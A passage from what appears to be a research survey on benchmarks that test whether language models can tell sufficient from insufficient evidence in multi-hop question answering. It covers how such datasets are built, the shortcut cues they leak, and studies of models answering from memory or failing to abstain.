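They also compared the transform with adversarial augmentation, a method that Jiang and Bansal had published in 2019, which adds misleading passages to the context. On the joint measure of answers and supporting sentences, the DiRe scores were:

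| Version of HotpotQA | DiRe score (F1) |
|---|---|
| With adversarial passages | 47 |
| Transformed | 36 |
| With adversarial passages, then transformed | 33 |

Once the transform was in place, adding misleading passages helped only a little, at least against XLNet. This is less than one would expect, given how much depends on having a passage like the one on Ghana. Perhaps HotpotQA's own distractors already included many such passages, or the added ones often didn't resemble the specific fact that the transform had deleted.

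Exact-match scores also fell on the transformed dataset, by about 18 points for XLNet and by more for the older recurrent network. One would expect this if both models had relied on shortcuts and the older one had relied on them more. Scores could also have fallen because a model that must label three contexts has more chances to make a mistake, or because wrong labels in the dataset made some questions impossible to get right. Trivedi and colleagues checked these last two explanations and concluded that neither could account for the fall.

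A current model might recognize each supporting passage more reliably than XLNet did in 2020, which would raise the transformed dataset's score above 40.7. That score was already high for a dataset meant to prevent disconnected reasoning. The transform can reduce the problem, but it doesn't guarantee that a high score requires connected facts.

### What counts as a fact

HotpotQA marks the supporting paragraphs and the supporting sentences within them, so the transform could delete either. Trivedi and colleagues deleted whole paragraphs because they found the sentence annotations too noisy.

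Deleting a single sentence can leave the same information nearby. If the first sentence of an article on India gives the year of independence and a later one mentions the celebrations of August 1947, a reader could still infer the year without the first sentence. Deleting by sentence can also produce more versions of a question than deleting by paragraph. A question with two supporting sentences in each of two paragraphs has three versions if each paragraph counts as one fact, and fifteen if each sentence does.

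Treating whole paragraphs as facts has a different weakness. When one sentence in a paragraph contains everything needed for the answer, as in some of the bridge questions that Min and colleagues examined, deleting the other paragraph leaves a context that is still sufficient, but the transform labels it insufficient. A designer could avoid some of these errors by defining a fact as the smallest block of text that contains all mentions of a piece of information, but somebody would have to mark those blocks.

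Either unit works best when the context is a set of separate, unordered passages. In continuous text, a deletion can leave a visible gap. If a story loses the sentence that introduces a character, the next sentence may start with a "she" that refers to no one. A model could learn to label such texts insufficient without considering the question. Trivedi and colleagues suggest carefully replacing facts in ordered text instead of deleting them. Replacement can also keep the number of passages fixed without a removal list, but the new text may contain its own cues.

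### What the annotations have to provide

The transform needs a complete list of supporting facts, each of which must be necessary, but it doesn't need the question broken into ordered steps. *XHotpotQA* (2026) formalizes a similar requirement by defining a question as strictly multi-hop only if it takes at least two steps and no incomplete part of the marked chain is enough to establish the answer.

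Many annotated questions don't clearly meet this condition. If the passage supporting the description of the industrialist is removed from the Kaiser Ventures question, for example, the context still names the company's only founder. A strict annotator would call this context insufficient because nothing confirms the description, while a more relaxed one would call it sufficient because only one person could be the answer. The transform always follows the strict reading, so the instructions to the model should explain that reading and say that memorized facts don't count as part of the context. Otherwise, a model that has memorized when the Cold War began could reasonably label the version without that passage sufficient.

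Datasets without supporting-fact annotations need another source of labels. *Sufficient Context* (2024) had a language model judge whether each existing context was sufficient. This method can label almost any dataset, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the judge. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, tested it on datasets where the labels were already known. For HotpotQA, they made insufficient contexts by removing the marked passages. GPT-4o correctly judged 84.0% of the HotpotQA contexts and 59.5% of those in the full version of MuSiQue, where chance is about 50% because about half of the contexts are insufficient.

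Newer models probably label sufficiency better than GPT-4o. But checking whether a chain of facts is complete requires following it, so a model's labeling errors are likely to concentrate on the questions that need the most reasoning. If a similar model is later tested on the dataset, it may make the same errors and have them scored as correct.

### Longer chains

Each additional supporting fact roughly doubles the number of versions. This is manageable for HotpotQA, where 7,405 validation questions with two facts each become 22,215 contexts. A dataset with longer chains has more contexts to run and is much harder to score well on. The last column below shows how often a model would label a whole group correctly if it got each label right 95% of the time, independently of the others.

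| Supporting facts | Versions | Paragraphs in each, from ten | Groups with every label right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 86% |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 70% |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 46% |

A model's labels on versions of the same question are unlikely to be independent, so the real decline is probably less steep. But a lower grouped score on four-fact questions could still come from the larger number of labels rather than difficulty with longer chains. Anyone comparing chains of different lengths should therefore also report how often the model labels a single version correctly.

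Errors in the dataset accumulate in the same way. If 2% of the insufficient labels were wrong, again independently, about 4% of two-fact questions and about 25% of four-fact questions would have at least one wrong label. A model that reasons correctly could not get credit for those questions.

The training data also becomes unbalanced. HotpotQA has two insufficient versions for every sufficient one, and a question that needs four facts would have fourteen. Trivedi and colleagues balanced HotpotQA by dropping half of the insufficient versions during training.

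A smaller design deletes one supporting fact from each insufficient version and one distractor from the sufficient version. This makes $n+1$ versions of $|C|-1$ passages, or five instead of fifteen for a four-fact question. These should be the hardest versions to label, because a consistent reader who finds a context insufficient would still find it insufficient after further deletions. The full transform would catch models that are inconsistent about this, but that alone doesn't seem to justify the extra versions.

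### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

The grouped score is meant to be strict, and results from Zhang and colleagues show what that strictness adds. They tested 39 language models on 1,000 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They asked each question twice, once with sufficient context and once with a supporting fact replaced by an irrelevant one. The models had to answer in the first case and abstain in the second. The table shows results for three of the models, with Qwen3.6-27B in its reasoning mode.

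| Model | Correct answer, sufficient context | Abstains, insufficient context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 84.5% | 61.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 86.1% | 20.9% | 16.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 30.8% | 80.4% | 22.4% |

Qwen scores slightly higher than Gemma on answers alone. Its paired score is 33 points lower than Gemma's because it answered most questions whether or not the context contained the evidence. Averaging Qwen's two separate scores would give 53.5%, which does not show how rarely it handled both contexts of a question correctly.

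The paired score does not show how a model fails. Qwen and Olmo both score poorly on it, but Qwen answers too readily, while Olmo abstains too often or answers incorrectly. Only the separate figures show this difference, so results on a transformed benchmark should include them alongside the paired score.

Another option is to compare scores within a question. Chen and colleagues use pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a program gives the sufficient context a higher score than the insufficient one. This measure gives partial credit on questions with many versions and doesn't require a cutoff between the two labels. But it can give full credit to a model that doesn't recognize when a context is insufficient. A model that is 95% confident that the complete context is sufficient and 90% confident that the incomplete one is sufficient has ranked them correctly, yet it would probably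 answer from both.

### Later versions for language models

More recent work on language models still mostly compares contexts for the same question, but without building all $2^n - 1$ versions. MuSiQue, for example, comes with one unanswerable version of each question. *SELD* (2026) used the 2,417 pairs in MuSiQue's development set to study evidence lost when software compresses a context. *FactCG* (2025) adapted the test to fact-checking models. It took claims whose evidence spans several sentences and compared the models' verdicts on sufficient and insufficient sets of sentences.

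*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) uses four contexts per question, regardless of the length of the chain. The first contains unrelated or weakly related text, the second contains part of the evidence, the third contains just enough, and the fourth contains enough with some extra. The researchers built these contexts for 2,400 training questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and trained Qwen2.5-3B to abstain on the first two and answer on the others. Their main measure is the share of questions on which the model first prefers the correct answer to abstaining when the evidence becomes sufficient. The trained model scored 0.807. The same model trained only on sufficient contexts scored zero because it never abstained.

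Using four contexts takes much less work than using fifteen, but only one of the four contains partial evidence. If that context for the India question keeps the Cold War passage and drops the one on India, a model can pass without being tested on the version that allows the shortcut. The full transform includes both versions.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, came closer to testing every combination. They gave the model three-hop questions from MuSiQue with none, one, two or all three supporting paragraphs, adding distractors so that every context had three paragraphs. Before the model answered, they measured the probability it assigned to answering now rather than looking for more information. They then sampled ten answers for each context to see how often the model was right.

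On questions where each step depends on the one before, the model's probability of answering was 0.71 when it had the first two supporting paragraphs but not the last, though only 6% of its answers were correct. The probability rose with every supporting paragraph, as if it depended on the number of relevant passages rather than on whether they completed the chain. After Li and colleagues trained the model to predict its own success rate, the probability of answering without the last paragraph fell from 0.71 to 0.16.

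They also replaced the two labels with this success rate, so that a context counts as sufficient to the degree that a particular model can answer from it. This definition is sensible for a system that has to decide whether to search for more documents, but in a rewritten benchmark it would bring the shortcut back. The models in their study often succeeded with the last paragraph and only one of the two before it, although a step was missing. A model that guesses India without the Cold War passage would likewise have a high success rate on that context, so the context would count as sufficient.

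## Cues left behind when evidence is removed or replaced

A sufficiency label tests reasoning only if a model can't predict it in some easier way. To make a context insufficient, a builder usually has to delete, replace or edit something, which can leave a construction cue, a trace that lets a model predict the label without the intended reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues removed one such cue from their transform by giving every version of a question the same number of passages. Two audits from 2026 found other cues, some strong enough to predict nearly every label in a dataset.

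### Four ways to make an insufficient item

Chen and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the birth year of the director of *Parasite*. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director, and another gives his birth year as 1969. Four common methods can make this evidence insufficient to answer the question.

The simplest way to remove the evidence is to delete the passage with the birth year. The context shrinks from two passages to one, so a model could predict the label by counting passages. Even if the builder keeps the number of passages equal, deletion can also remove some of the question's words from the context.

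Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, removed evidence from puzzles in which the solver infers the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. They looked for words that appear in only one example and deleted the example whose loss would affect the most questions. In a Pali puzzle, this was the only example with the word *hoti* ("is"). If a question contains *hoti*, a model can detect that something is missing by searching the remaining examples for the word. That is reasonable in a translation puzzle, where the missing word is the missing information, but the context for a multi-hop question can contain all the question's words and still lack the fact that links them.

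Substitution replaces the birth-year passage with another, such as one about an award that *Parasite* won. The number of passages stays the same, but a replacement picked at random will probably have little to do with the question, so a model could pick out the passage that doesn't belong.

A question swap keeps both passages and asks for the director's birthplace instead. The passages are identical in the two versions, so they can't reveal the label, but the wording of the question can if the builder produced the unanswerable questions differently from the answerable ones.

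Finally, a builder can edit the entity that links the passages. If the edited second passage gives 1969 as Alfred Hitchcock's birth year, the context no longer answers the question, although it has the same number of passages and almost the same words. But Hitchcock was born in 1899, so a model might detect the error without using the other passage.

### Hand-written questions in SQuAD 2.0

Researchers were already concerned about such cues in 2018. Every question in the original SQuAD had an answer in its paragraph, so a model only had to find the most likely phrase. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions written by crowd workers. Each of these questions had to refer to things in the paragraph, so that word overlap wouldn't reveal which questions were unanswerable. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible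 wrong answer of the right type, so that a model couldn't tell just by checking whether the paragraph mentioned, say, a company.

One paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, but doesn't name the treaty. A worker wrote an unanswerable question asking for the treaty's name, and a careless reader might pick the Bald Eagle Protection Act because it is a plausible answer. When people and models gave wrong answers to unanswerable questions, about half of those answers exactly matched the plausible one.

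To see whether writing questions by hand was worthwhile, Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained and tested models on program-generated unanswerable questions. Their best model scored 67.6 F1 on the hand-written questions, compared with 83.0 when the program paired existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article and 89.6 when it swapped names, numbers and antonyms by rule.

Writing unanswerable questions by hand can introduce both errors and cues. When researchers inspected 100 handwritten questions that were meant to be unanswerable, 7 turned out to be answerable. Another 9 relied on adding or removing a negation, as in a question about which pharmacy functions "have never been outsourced". If workers use "never" more often in unanswerable questions, the word becomes a cue. Similar cues can arise even when people write questions without seeing the document. *Challenges in Information-Seeking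 QA* (2020) found that models could easily predict answerability from the question alone in two datasets collected that way, Natural Questions and TyDi QA.

### The cue audit by Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues measured how well simple cues predict sufficiency in six datasets. They put items made from the same question or passage into a group and compared each sufficient item with each insufficient one in its group. They then calculated pairwise accuracy, the share of these pairs that a program ranks correctly, with ties counting half:

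$$\text{PA} = \frac{\sum_g \sum_{a \in S_g} \sum_{b \in I_g} \left( \mathbf{1}[s(a) > s(b)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s(a) = s(b)] \right)}{\sum_g |S_g|\,|I_g|}$$

Here $S_g$ and $I_g$ are the sufficient and insufficient items in group $g$, and $s$ is the program's score. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A result far below 0.5 also means the scores predict the label, because reversing the ranking would put the result equally far above 0.5.

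They tested four cues:

- The number of passages.
- A classifier that sees only the question.
- A classifier that sees only the passages.
- The lowest overlap between the question and any one passage, measured as the share of the question's words that the passage contains, with rarer words counting more.

They then added the same 20 passages to both sides of each pair and measured the last two cues again.

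| Dataset | Passage count | Question only | Lowest overlap | Lowest overlap, padded | Passages only | Passages only, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (substitution) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.941 | 0.510 | 0.763 | 0.743 |
| MuSiQue (substitution) | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.502 | 0.759 | 0.768 |
| NeoQA (deletion) | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.515 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (question swap) | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.577 | 0.535 | 0.500 | 0.484 |
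| New Wikipedia articles (question swap) | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.939 | 0.544 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| IIRC (original labels) | 0.891 | 0.691 | 0.248 | 0.500 | 0.839 | 0.665 |

The crowd workers who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions left only weak cues. Chen and colleagues found that counting shared words scored 0.993 at telling the answerable questions from unrelated ones, but 0.573 at telling them from the hand-written unanswerable ones.

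A quality check can create a cue, as it did in the questions on new Wikipedia articles. A language model wrote the unanswerable questions by adding or substituting an entity, and a program then checked that the entity didn't appear in the passage. This made it likely that the questions were unanswerable, but it also guaranteed that they contained a name missing from the passage, and overlap alone scored 0.939.

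For HotpotQA, Chen and colleagues replaced a supporting passage with one from a different question. The replacement typically covered 4.6% of the question's weighted words, compared with 44.8% for the original. After padding, both the original and altered contexts usually contained an added passage with even lower overlap, so the lowest overlap was the same in both contexts for 97.9% of pairs and was no longer a useful cue. But the replacement was still in the altered context, and a different measure could still detect the difference.

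The classifier given only the passages, which counts words and word pairs, scored 0.743 after padding. Perhaps the articles that HotpotQA's workers wrote questions about differ in topic or style from the distractors. Padding did little to remove this cue in HotpotQA and nothing to remove it in MuSiQue.

Another approach is to keep only the pairs that match on a cue. Chen and colleagues built a sufficiency scorer called RINSE, which scored 0.926 on IIRC overall but 0.773 on the 414 pairs with equal passage counts. On HotpotQA, its score fell from 0.853 to 0.776 on pairs with equal lowest overlap. The matched pairs may be harder for other reasons, so these drops don't show exactly how much RINSE gained from the cues.

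Matching pairs on one cue can also strengthen another. The researchers selected 832 NeoQA pairs in which both contexts had the same number of supporting passages. In 831 of them, the sufficient context had fewer passages in total. A small language model asked whether the evidence was sufficient scored 0.112 on these pairs, far below chance, perhaps because it favored longer contexts.

### What models learn from cued items

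The audit shows only that a model could use these cues. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested whether models do use them in fact verification, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. They trained three small language models on data in which every insufficient item had a fixed placeholder instead of evidence. The models recognized insufficient items with an F1 of 1.000 when the items contained the placeholder, and 0.000 when they contained evidence that was related to the claim but didn't settle it. The models had learned to recognize the placeholder, and this happened in all five training runs of each model.

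Training on unrelated passages worked only a little better. On 54 difficult items that people had confirmed were insufficient, the resulting model labeled 21.6% correctly, compared with 91.5% after training on a balanced mixture of five constructions. Training on the placeholder data reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the difficult items from 96.3% to 1.1%, although the first figure was high partly because the model used the "insufficient" label too often.

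Qiu and colleagues also found that correctly labeled items can still contain cues to how they were made. Among human-checked items with insufficient evidence, simple text features could almost completely separate those taken from the same document from those made in other ways.

The same three researchers built a sufficiency checker, *SURE-RAG* (2026), that scored 0.895 on items constructed from HotpotQA, against 0.728 for GPT-4o. On HaluBench, which tests whether answers are faithful to their sources and has no controlled evidence conditions, the checker scored 0.334 against GPT-4o's 0.739. A checker that had learned construction cues would probably show this reversal, but the two tests also differ in subject, answer length and the meaning of their labels.

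### Separating the broken chain from the edit

Editing a linking entity avoids the simpler cues. In ChainCheck, Han and colleagues trained a classifier on surface features of MuSiQue contexts, such as word overlap with the question, length and near-duplicate passages. It ranked the original context above the insufficient one at these rates:

| How the insufficient context was made | Surface-only score (chance 0.5) |
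|---|---|
| Deleting all supporting passages | 0.959 |
| Deleting one step of the chain | 0.922 |
| Changing the linking entity in the later passage | 0.568 |

The low score for entity changes doesn't rule out cues that this classifier couldn't see, such as Hitchcock's wrong birth year. Han and colleagues therefore added a version with the same kind of edit but an intact chain:

| Version | Director of *Parasite*, first passage | Person with birth year 1969, second passage | Chain |
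|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bong Joon-ho | Bong Joon-ho | Intact |
| Consistently edited | Alfred Hitchcock | Alfred Hitchcock | Intact |
| Broken | Bong Joon-ho | Alfred Hitchcock | Broken |

The consistently edited version is false but still sufficient, because a reader who follows the passages gets the answer 1969. If a model treats it as insufficient, the model is responding to the edit.

Let $W(X > Y)$ be the share of pairs in which a model scores version $X$ above version $Y$, with ties counting half. Han and colleagues define three quantities:

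$$\text{chain effect} = W(\text{consistent} > \text{broken}) - 0.5$$

$$\text{edit effect} = W(\text{original} > \text{consistent}) - 0.5$$

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{chain effect} - |\text{edit effect}|$$

An ordinary benchmark would report only $W(\text{original} > \text{broken})$. A model that follows the chain and ignores edits would score 1 on that measure, with a chain effect of 0.5 and an edit effect of 0. A model that only detects edits would also score 1, but with a chain effect of 0 and an edit effect of 0.5.

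The table shows results for two systems built on Qwen3.8-27B. The probe is a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states to separate original from broken contexts in MuSiQue. The judge is the same model without extra training, asked whether the context is sufficient.

| System and dataset | Original above broken | Chain effect | Edit effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, MuSiQue | 0.968 | −0.025 | 0.438 | −0.463 |
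| Judge, MuSiQue | 0.889 | 0.312 | 0.102 | 0.210 |
| Probe, HotpotQA | 0.995 | 0.192 | 0.432 | −0.240 |
| Judge, HotpotQA | 0.969 | 0.321 | 0.303 | 0.018 |

On MuSiQue, choosing between the probe and the judge by their ordinary scores would favor the wrong one. The probe scores higher, but it does no better than chance at telling an intact chain from a broken one when both contain an edit. The judge responds more to the chain than to the edit.

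Some of the judge's edit effect may come from noticing false statements about real people. When Han and colleagues replaced real names with invented ones, the judge's effect on MuSiQue fell from 0.102 to zero. The trained systems still showed edit effects with the invented names, so conflict with known facts can't fully explain theirs.

In 125 of 463 candidate pairs, the consistent edit in the control version changed the overlap between the first passage and the question, which would have created another cue. A program that checked each version found these pairs, and the researchers dropped them.

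### The pattern that did not replicate

The first MuSiQue results were exploratory, so Han and colleagues wrote down three predictions before testing more data. The two about selectivity were that the trained systems would respond more to the edit than to the chain, and that the judge would respond more to the chain. Both held on 122 further MuSiQue pairs. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the judge again responded more to the chain, but so did five of the six trained systems.

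Neither of the two fully held on 2,276 pairs from HotpotQA. One of six trained systems didn't clearly respond more to the edit, and the judge's selectivity was 0.018, with a 95% interval (−0.007 to 0.042) that includes zero.

The HotpotQA result deserves more weight than the earlier ones because of how the records depend on each other. Many of the MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA records use the same articles, so a few unusual articles can affect many records at once. To measure this, the researchers grouped records linked by shared documents and calculated the effective number of groups,

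$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_g n_g\right)^2}{\sum_g n_g^2},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of records in group $g$. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, one group contained 76% of the 436 records, and the effective number was below two. The further MuSiQue records had an effective number of about 18. When the researchers resampled whole groups there, the interval for the judge's selectivity widened from 0.025–0.262 to −0.089–0.341. In the HotpotQA set, no two pairs shared a document.

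The HotpotQA result also depends on how much text each version changes. The consistent version edits two passages and the broken version edits only one, so a system that penalizes edits will tend to rank the consistent version lower, which reduces its chain effect. Han and colleagues made another broken version that edits both passages but gives them different names, such as Kurosawa in the first and Hitchcock in the second. With this version, the judge's selectivity on HotpotQA rose from 0.018 to 0.171, and the probe's rose from −0.240 to −0.019. The original prediction still failed, because it was about the unmatched version, but much of the apparent difference between models came from the unequal amount of editing.

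### Scores that need no chain

Han and colleagues also built a program that can't connect passages, because it computes the probability Llama-3.1-8B assigns to each passage separately and then combines the results. On 2,214 HotpotQA pairs, it scored 0.997 at ranking the original context above the broken one, about as well as the best systems they tested. The surface classifier's score of 0.568 doesn't conflict with this, because that classifier used word overlap and length and was tested on a different dataset.

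A crossed design can defeat this program. It uses two replacement names to make four versions, two with the same name in both passages (Hitchcock–Hitchcock and Kurosawa–Kurosawa) and two with different names (Hitchcock–Kurosawa and Kurosawa–Hitchcock). Every edited passage appears once in an intact chain and once in a broken one, so a program that adds up separate scores for the passages must score exactly at chance on average. All 11 systems that Han and colleagues tested did better than chance, so they responded to something about how the passages fit together.

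The cue may only be whether the names match. A program that checks for the same name in both passages gets the highest possible score on the crossed test. Matching names is part of following a chain, but this program doesn't use the question, so it can't determine whether the link is the one the question is about.

ChainCheck also lacks a fourth version, a broken chain in unedited text. Without it, the researchers can't tell whether breaking the chain affects a model differently in unedited text, and the chain and edit effects don't add up to the ordinary score.

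The closest substitute for deliberately removing evidence is probably to use evidence that a search engine failed to find. Chen and colleagues compared the top five passages from two search methods, one that compares words and one that compares meaning, and kept 3,149 pairs in which only one set had all the supporting passages. Although nobody edited the passages, the search method was still a cue. On HotpotQA, always choosing the set from the method that compares meaning identified the complete set 79.6% of the time.

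### What this means for the sufficiency transform

Counting passages doesn't reveal the label in the transform, but word overlap with the question still may. The supporting passage removed from each insufficient version will usually share more words with the question than the distractor removed from the sufficient version. For example, if the question mentions the Cold War and only one passage does, deleting that passage removes the phrase from the context. A model could then predict the label by checking whether all the question's main words appear in the context.

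The surface-only score of 0.922 for deleting one step in MuSiQue suggests that this cue could be strong, but that is an inference from related datasets, not a measurement on the transformed HotpotQA. The cue may be weaker there for two reasons. First, HotpotQA's own distractors share words with the question by design, unlike those that Chen and colleagues took from other questions. Second, a good grouped score requires an overlap cutoff that works across different questions, which pairwise accuracy doesn't require.

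Trivedi and colleagues' probe for the transformed dataset probably detects part of this problem, because a model can check each passage for words without connecting the passages. Some of XLNet's DiRe score of 40.7 may therefore come from word overlap.

A builder could try to remove the cue by deleting a distractor with about as much overlap as the supporting passage from the sufficient version, instead of a random one. But this would tend to delete the best distractors, such as the passage on Ghana's independence, from the version in which the model has to choose between India and Ghana. If the builder first added several high-overlap distractors to every version, some would remain after the deletion.

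### Controls a builder can add

The most useful control for any method that changes text is an edit-only version, which alters the wording but keeps the evidence. Its label is the same as the original's, so if the model's sufficiency score drops, missing evidence can't be the cause. If a language model rewrites the passages, the benchmark builder can have it rewrite the sufficient context too, with instructions to keep every fact.

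*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used a similar control for images. The study removed objects from 500 pictures with an image editor and then had the same editor reproduce the originals without removing anything. The reproductions changed the tested model's answers much less than the removals did, so editing artifacts alone couldn't explain the effect.

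The amount of editing should also match between sufficient and insufficient versions. For the India question, a builder could change the year in both passages, using the crossed design:

| Start of the Cold War | India's independence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1953 | Sufficient |
| 1961 | 1961 | Sufficient |
| 1953 | 1961 | Insufficient |
| 1961 | 1953 | Insufficient |

Each version has two edited passages, and each edited passage appears once with each label, so a model has to compare the years to predict the labels. Adding the original version, with 1947 in both passages, shows how much the editing itself affects the model. For deletion, the equivalent is to remove the same number of passages from each version and, where possible, to choose passages of similar length and overlap.

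Padding is the easiest control to add because it only requires giving every version of a question the same extra passages. It can hide differences in overlap and make differences in passage count less noticeable. But it also makes the relevant passages harder to find, which may be unrelated to the intended skill. With 20 added passages, RINSE's average score fell from 0.847 to 0.804, and its score on IIRC fell from 0.925 to 0.790. Both hidden cues and added difficulty could have contributed to these drops.

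The added passages can also supply the missing evidence by accident. Chen and colleagues screened theirs for answer strings, repeated titles and passages that had supported the same question. They flagged at most 8.3% of the insufficient items, and leaving those out barely changed the results. After padding, a builder should rerun the passages-only classifier, because it may still detect cues that the overlap measure no longer shows.

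## Models that answer from memory or do not abstain

A benchmark builder can match the length, wording and editing of two contexts but can't control the many facts that a large language model learned in training. The model may therefore still answer from memory after the builder deletes the passage containing the answer. A model that never learned the answer may still guess, because ordinary scoring gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer.

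Answering from memory and failing to abstain affect probe instances as well as sufficiency labels. Suppose a model told to give its best guess still answers correctly after 70% of evidence deletions, so its Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) is 30%. If the prompt also allows the reply "unanswerable", and the model replies that way in half of those cases, BNR rises to 65%, although the questions and the model are the same. A researcher looking for shortcuts should therefore ask for a best guess on probe instances and allow abstention only when testing sufficiency.

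### Three abilities in one score

Take the India question, with the Ghana passage in every version of the context. The model must answer from the context or reply "unanswerable", and it gets credit only if it handles all three versions correctly. Four imaginary models might respond as follows:

| Model | Other distractor deleted | Cold War passage deleted | India passage deleted | Grouped score |
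|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has all three abilities | "India" | "Unanswerable" | "Unanswerable" | 1 |
| Does not connect the dates | "Ghana" | "Unanswerable" | "Ghana" | 0 |
| Does not separate memory from context | "India" | "India" | "India" | 0 |
| Detects the gap but answers anyway | "India" | "India" | "Ghana" | 0 |

Only the model that answers "Ghana" with the full evidence has failed at multi-hop reasoning. The model that always answers "India" may have used the memorized fact that the Cold War began in 1947 and correctly connected it to the India passage. Its mistake was to use that fact as if it were in the context.

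The model in the last row can identify what the context lacks but doesn't follow the instruction to abstain. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes this behavior in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They often identify the missing information in those steps, then replace it with an assumption and answer confidently.

To help distinguish these failures, a researcher could ask the model in a separate run whether the context gives the year the Cold War began. If the model wrongly answers yes, it isn't tracking the context. If it correctly answers no but named a country in the original run, the problem is its failure to abstain.

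### Twelve models told to abstain

Chen and colleagues gave 12 language models 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient items, drawn evenly from the six datasets in their cue audit. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient items and refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. The table shows six of the models.

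| Model | Answered, sufficient | Answered, insufficient | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 81.7% | 40.0% | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.3% | 48.7% | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.0% | 40.7% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 61.3% | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.3% | 53.7% | 16.6 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.7% | 99.3% | 0.4 |

The difference between the two rates is more informative than either alone. Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer insufficient items than the much larger Qwen3-8B, but mainly because it refused more often regardless of the evidence. These models are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the 24-token limit on answers left them little room to reason. The test also counts any answer to an insufficient item, so it doesn't distinguish correct recall from a wrong guess.

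*SELD* counted how often four models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, repeated their correct answers to MuSiQue questions when given the unanswerable versions. When a model had answered correctly with the full context and gave a usable answer to the unanswerable version, it repeated the correct answer in 18.3% to 22.4% of cases. The three newer models tested by Tao and colleagues kept about three quarters of their correct MuSiQue answers when a piece of evidence was removed. The newer models probably know more, but the two studies also removed evidence in different ways, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

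An unchanged answer isn't good evidence that the model knows the correct answer either. *SELD* also used a control context that kept all the key paragraphs. When a model gave the same answer with the full, unanswerable and control contexts, that answer was correct only 15% to 29% of the time.

### The design behind *Sufficient Context*

In *Sufficient Context*, Hailey Joren and colleagues report that leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Unlike the deletion experiments, this study did not remove any evidence. It used 500 HotpotQA questions with five passages found by a search program, 500 answerable MuSiQue questions with their own passages, and 452 FreshQA questions, which are about changing facts, with text from web pages that people had chosen. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each context was sufficient.

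Gemini agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test items, but its labels for MuSiQue are harder to trust. It judged 55.4% of the contexts insufficient, although MuSiQue marks all of those questions as answerable. Some of the correct answers counted as coming from insufficient contexts may therefore have come from the text. On the roughly 52 test items that people labeled insufficient, the five models tested were right only 7.7% to 23.1% of the time. The researchers picked those items to be difficult, so the rate for ordinary questions could be higher.

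Memory is also only one explanation for the correct answers. Joren and colleagues still found many after excluding questions the model could answer without any context. Some were answers to questions a model can guess, such as yes-or-no questions or a choice between two bands. In other cases, the context supplied part of the answer and the model filled in the rest. For example, one context listed the actresses in a film but not their television roles, so the model had to know which of them had appeared in *Married... with Children*.

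The prompt may also have discouraged abstention. It told models to use only the search results and to end with "The answer is:", and it didn't mention that they could decline to answer.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that the model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the search had failed to find enough evidence. Those questions may have been harder to begin with, so the insufficient text may not account for all of the increase.

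### Abstention as a second skill

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often when they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. But these rates cover all questions, including those that the text made answerable, where abstaining less is an improvement.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used 300 questions that neither the text nor the model's memory should be able to answer. Models could search the online wiki for the video game *Minecraft* as it stood on March 31, 2025, and the questions concerned features documented only after that date. The researchers checked for prior knowledge by asking these 300 questions without any text. Another 700 questions had answers in the older pages.

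They tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models both with and without a reasoning mode. Supplying five retrieved passages increased correct abstention in 38 configurations, although the falling rates in *Sufficient Context* might suggest the opposite. Letting the model request up to two more searches then lowered correct abstention in 30 configurations, while average answer accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention.

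Several results suggest that reasoning can make abstention worse. In *DeclineCraft*, turning on the reasoning mode without retrieval lowered correct abstention for 8 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, by 14 points on average. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that abstention lagged further behind answering in reasoning models than in versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites a similar finding from an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench.

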